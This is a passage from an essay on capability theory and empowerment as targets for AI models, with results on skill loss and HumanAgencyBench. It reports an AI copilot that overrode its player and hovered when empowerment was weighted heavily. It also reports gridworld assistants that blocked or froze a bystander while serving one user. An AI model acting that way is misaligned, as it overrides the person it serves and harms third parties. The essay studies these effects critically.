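Ruth's mood and standards can adjust to a worse life, but getting used to being unable to write a report doesn't make her able to write one. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen built the capability approach partly on this difference, in his writing about poverty. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time, such as a landless laborer or a wife whose husband controls everything she does, often learn to want little and to enjoy what they have. A government that judged them by their contentment might conclude that they needed less help than a dissatisfied rich man. Sen argued that it should look at what people can actually do and be.

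According to LibreTexts, many writers give this kind of adaptation as a reason to reject happiness as an account of wellbeing. Ruth's case is much milder than those Sen had in mind. But she could be as content in December as in January, even though she can no longer write her reports alone and has nobody to call on a bad evening.

### Capabilities and functionings

Robeyns and Byskov explain in *The Capability Approach* (2025) that being well nourished, traveling and getting married are examples of capabilities, and that a capability a person has realized is a functioning. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could have dinner. Similarly, Ruth might spend Friday evening with her assistant when two friends would gladly have come over, or because she has nobody left to ask. She has the option of seeing friends only in the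 first case, but her log and her mood could look the same in both.

Sen declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter and preferred to leave the choice to public debate. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten, including bodily health, play, practical reason (the ability to plan one's own life) and affiliation (the ability to live with and care about others). She derives the list from what human dignity requires and wants constitutions to guarantee everyone each capability up to a threshold, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*.

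In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that her list avoids some of the usual worries about paternalism because it aims at capabilities, which people remain free not to use. But she concedes that her idea of practical reason stresses critical reflection in a way that doesn't match how many people think. Someone who is happy to follow a tradition or a trusted adviser might seem to lack something she has never missed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Alison Jaggar thinks Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, and Bernard Williams asks what counts as a capability. Both criticisms are problems for an assistant's developer. The company has far more power over the list than Ruth does, and "being able to write a report" could mean writing it alone, with a dictionary or with an AI.

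Ruth could draw up the list of capabilities herself, but if a capability counts only because she wants it, her adapted wants will affect the list. LibreTexts raises this problem for the capability approach in general. If she decided in December that her friends were tiresome, she would leave friendship off. A list she wrote in January would be safer for the same reason her other early commitments were.

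### Counting reachable futures

Engineers have a formal relative of capability that needs no list. Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect her future states:

empowerment = the maximum of *I*(actions; resulting state)

Here *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing her actions reduces our uncertainty about what happens next. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions. Communications engineers call this quantity channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry. The channel here is the world, which carries information from her actions to what happens next.

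If each action reliably leads to one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Suppose Ruth is leaving a room through one of four open doors, each leading to a different place. She has log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If someone locks two of the doors, she has log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit.

The outcomes also have to depend on what she does. If a broken elevator takes her to one of four floors at random, whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits. If she chooses between two floors and the elevator goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits.

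### Helping without guessing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used empowerment to train assistants that don't know what the person wants. They added it to whatever other reward the assistant had:

reward = other reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

The usual alternative is goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's goal from her behavior and helps her reach it. The researchers compared the two in a gridworld, a simulation on a small board of squares. The person started in the middle with heavy blocks on all four sides, which the assistant could move. When the goal-inference assistant considered two possible goals and one was right, the person always reached her goal, in about 2.6 steps. When neither was right, she reached it 55% of the time. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the square she wanted, and she then waited next to it, so the assistant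 learned nothing new from her behavior. With the empowerment-maximizing assistant, she always reached her goal but took 4.8 steps.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Empowerment was too slow to compute during play, so as a rough substitute they measured how widely the lander's position varied across ten random simulated flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term.

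Plain empowerment counts everything a person could bring about, including things she would never do. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore use "effective empowerment", which measures the influence of the actions she tends to take. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, raising it guarantees her a certain level of reward on average. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is not true of real people. They tested the method on simulated people, including in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

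This change gives up some of what made capability attractive as a target. Someone who uses all four doors equally often has 2 bits of effective empowerment, but someone who always leaves by the same door has 0, because her choice carries no information. She scores the same as someone for whom the other three doors are locked. If Ruth had already stopped calling her friends, she would lose no effective empowerment when they stopped answering, and the fox would lose none either.

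### Training language models to step aside

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applied the idea to a language model that suggests code while a programmer types. The assistant should write the next few words if they are easy to predict, since writing them has little influence on how the program turns out, but it should stop when they are hard to predict, because the programmer is probably making a real choice.

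To train it, they cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The combined probability is 0.68 after three words and 0.41 after four, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop. This training required no ratings, and the programs came from another language model standing in for human programmers.

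A simulated programmer solved hard problems nearly three times as often, on average, with the trained assistants as with assistants trained by ordinary imitation. In a double-blind study of 18 people, 78% preferred the trained assistant to an untrained version of the same model. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and people accepted a slightly larger share of them (8.1% against 6.2%).

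Preference and acceptance are forms of approval, though, and the study didn't test what the programmers could do afterward. Beginners need to practice writing predictable code, so an assistant that always writes it for them could hold them back, even if it suits an expert.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to the gridworld. The assistant moved boxes to help one user, and the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been had the assistant acted at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

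| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximized the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way, and others left the bystander stuck in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, and Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. Both objectives caused harm, but maximizing empowerment caused much less when the assistant was most powerful.

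The experiment used boxes on a board, so it can't show how often this would happen in an office. The paper's everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, so nobody else can plan their work. When the researchers gave the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the objective, that empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts where the bystander had been losing out, and didn't change significantly in the rest. But the user then reached fewer goals, so a developer would have to decide how much of Ruth's convenience to give up for her colleagues.

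### What people can do when the assistant is gone

Skills are easier to measure than empowerment, because researchers can take the assistant away and give people a test. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did this with high-school mathematics students. Students who practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports. Bastani and colleagues think these students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Another group used a tutor that gave hints and withheld the answers. They solved 127% more practice problems but did only about as well on the test as students who had practiced alone, so the guardrails mostly prevented the harm without raising test scores.

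In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 people, mostly junior software engineers, to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken right afterward without AI, that half scored about 50% and the others about 65%. The paper gives the gap as 17%, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because people who worked by hand had run into more errors and fixed them. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

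Both groups said they enjoyed the task, so a satisfaction survey would probably have missed the difference. The group without AI did report learning more, which suggests that people partly notice what they are giving up. They may accept it anyway. In two early pilots, 25 to 35% of the people told to work without AI still used it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

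Larger experiments have found a similar pattern, with smaller effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, this group got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who never had the AI, and skipped more problems. But the researchers had excluded anyone who did badly on the earlier problems, and weak participants could pass that check with the AI's help. In a second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The losses were concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI.

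Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to separate how often people ask for help from how hard they work before asking. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with paid hints available to some of them, then alone again. People without hints improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute and people with cheap hints by 1.32, which is only weak evidence of an effect. The share of time people spent thinking before they asked predicted improvement, but the number of hints didn't once the researchers accounted for starting ability and effort. If the relationship with thinking time is causal, Ruth's assistant could protect her writing by asking for her rough draft first.

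People can also misjudge what they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage once the help was removed. They still rated their unassisted performance higher than people who had never had help rated theirs. Those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it. Only people who often explained their reasoning to the AI did clearly better than the group that never had help.

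All of these experiments tested people soon after they had used an AI, and mostly on material they were learning or practicing. Ruth could already write reports in January, so her risk is losing a skill she has. The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that after several clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, compared with 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients differed between the two periods, and that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly. I would treat the result as a reason to run a better study.

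Some people may use AI to become more skilled. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of competitive programmers. Among those who reached a major contest that bans AI, programmers whose practice had shifted more toward an AI-assisted style tended to do better. But programmers who had let AI replace their practice probably didn't qualify, so this result can't show how AI affects the average programmer.

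### Grading the assistant instead of the user

Testing users takes time, so some researchers instead test assistants for behavior that should support users. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) used language models to help write tests for six such behaviors in *HumanAgencyBench*. They tested each behavior with 500 simulated requests, and another model graded the replies.

| Behavior | Average score of 25 models |
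|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | 39% |
| Encourage learning | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | 33% |
| Ask clarifying questions | 24% |

In one learning test, a statistics student asks the model to help them work out why a number keeps falling, but without explaining it directly. Models typically gave a detailed explanation that ended with the answer. The test for value manipulation checks whether the model steers people with odd priorities, such as a love of palindromes, toward conventional ones like money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on this test.

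Newer models didn't always score higher. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. That suggests the behavior depends more on developers' choices than on their models' abilities. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether users become more capable. Each test is a single exchange, while Ruth's difficulties come from hundreds of exchanges. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against maximizing the scores and accept that some users may reasonably prefer a low-scoring assistant. An experienced user who knows her question is vague might want a quick best guess instead of a clarifying question.

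### Where the target goes wrong

Empowerment counts options whether or not anyone values them. Suppose Ruth's assistant offers her 16 report templates, which is 4 bits of choice. Raising the number to 32 adds 1 bit. If Ruth has no friends, giving her one person she could call also adds 1 bit, because she can now spend the evening alone or in company. A system that maximized bits would have no reason to prefer the friend, and templates are much easier to produce. A list of valued capabilities fixes this but reopens the argument about who writes the list.

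Some people also have good reason to let an ability fade. Ruth may hate writing reports and want the time for something else, and most people don't regret being unable to do long division. Capability theorists can say that she should keep the ability but needn't use it. That answer only partly works for skills, because they fade without use, so a developer who wants to protect Ruth's writing has to get her to write now and then.

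Other abilities last only while the user has access to the assistant. Say Ruth's reports scored 5 out of 10 in January, and by December they score 9 with the assistant and 3 without it. If the assistant is available 95% of the time, her reports average 8.7, and she is better off than in January as long as it is available more than a third of the time. People depend on glasses and electricity in the same way. But a company can raise the price of an assistant or withdraw it, and Ruth has less bargaining power as her score without it falls.

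Finally, a capable person can be unhappy. Ruth could write well, have friends to call and still feel miserable most evenings. Capability theorists can add happiness to their list, but they must then weigh it against everything else on it. Happiness and skill do conflict in teaching, where Anthropic suggests that "getting painfully stuck" is likely important for mastery. An assistant that optimized only for Ruth's writing ability would leave her stuck even at midnight before a deadline.

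### A goal or a limit

Du and colleagues' copilot shows what can happen when empowerment becomes the main goal. It steadied the lander when empowerment had a small weight, but when the weight was large, it overrode the player and hovered, presumably because a lander in the air can still go to many places and one on the ground can't. Many things people want, such as marrying, choosing a career and sending off a finished report, involve giving up options, so an assistant that mainly protected Ruth's options could talk her out of all of them.

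For a student, capability is still the right goal, because she came to learn to do something. For most of what Ruth does, it seems to work better as a limit. The assistant would do what she asks as long as the abilities she listed in January don't fall below a level she set. She might list report writing but not tax forms. A limit doesn't reward the system for adding templates, and it is easier to measure than a goal because the developer only has to detect a decline. Ruth could draft one report alone every three months, and someone who didn't know the dates could compare it with her January work.

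A limit on how far her writing ability may decline also has weaknesses. It gives the assistant no reason to improve her writing, and if she sets it at 80% of her January standard, a system that gains from doing her work for her may let her ability fall to 80%. She also needs to be able to change the limit as her life changes, but by December she may want to lower it because she has spent a year not writing. The limit covers only her own abilities, so her colleagues would need limits too.

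Friendship is harder to protect this way than writing. Ruth can only find out whether Maya would still come over by asking her. To estimate the answer, an assistant would have to record who Ruth's friends are and how often they reply.
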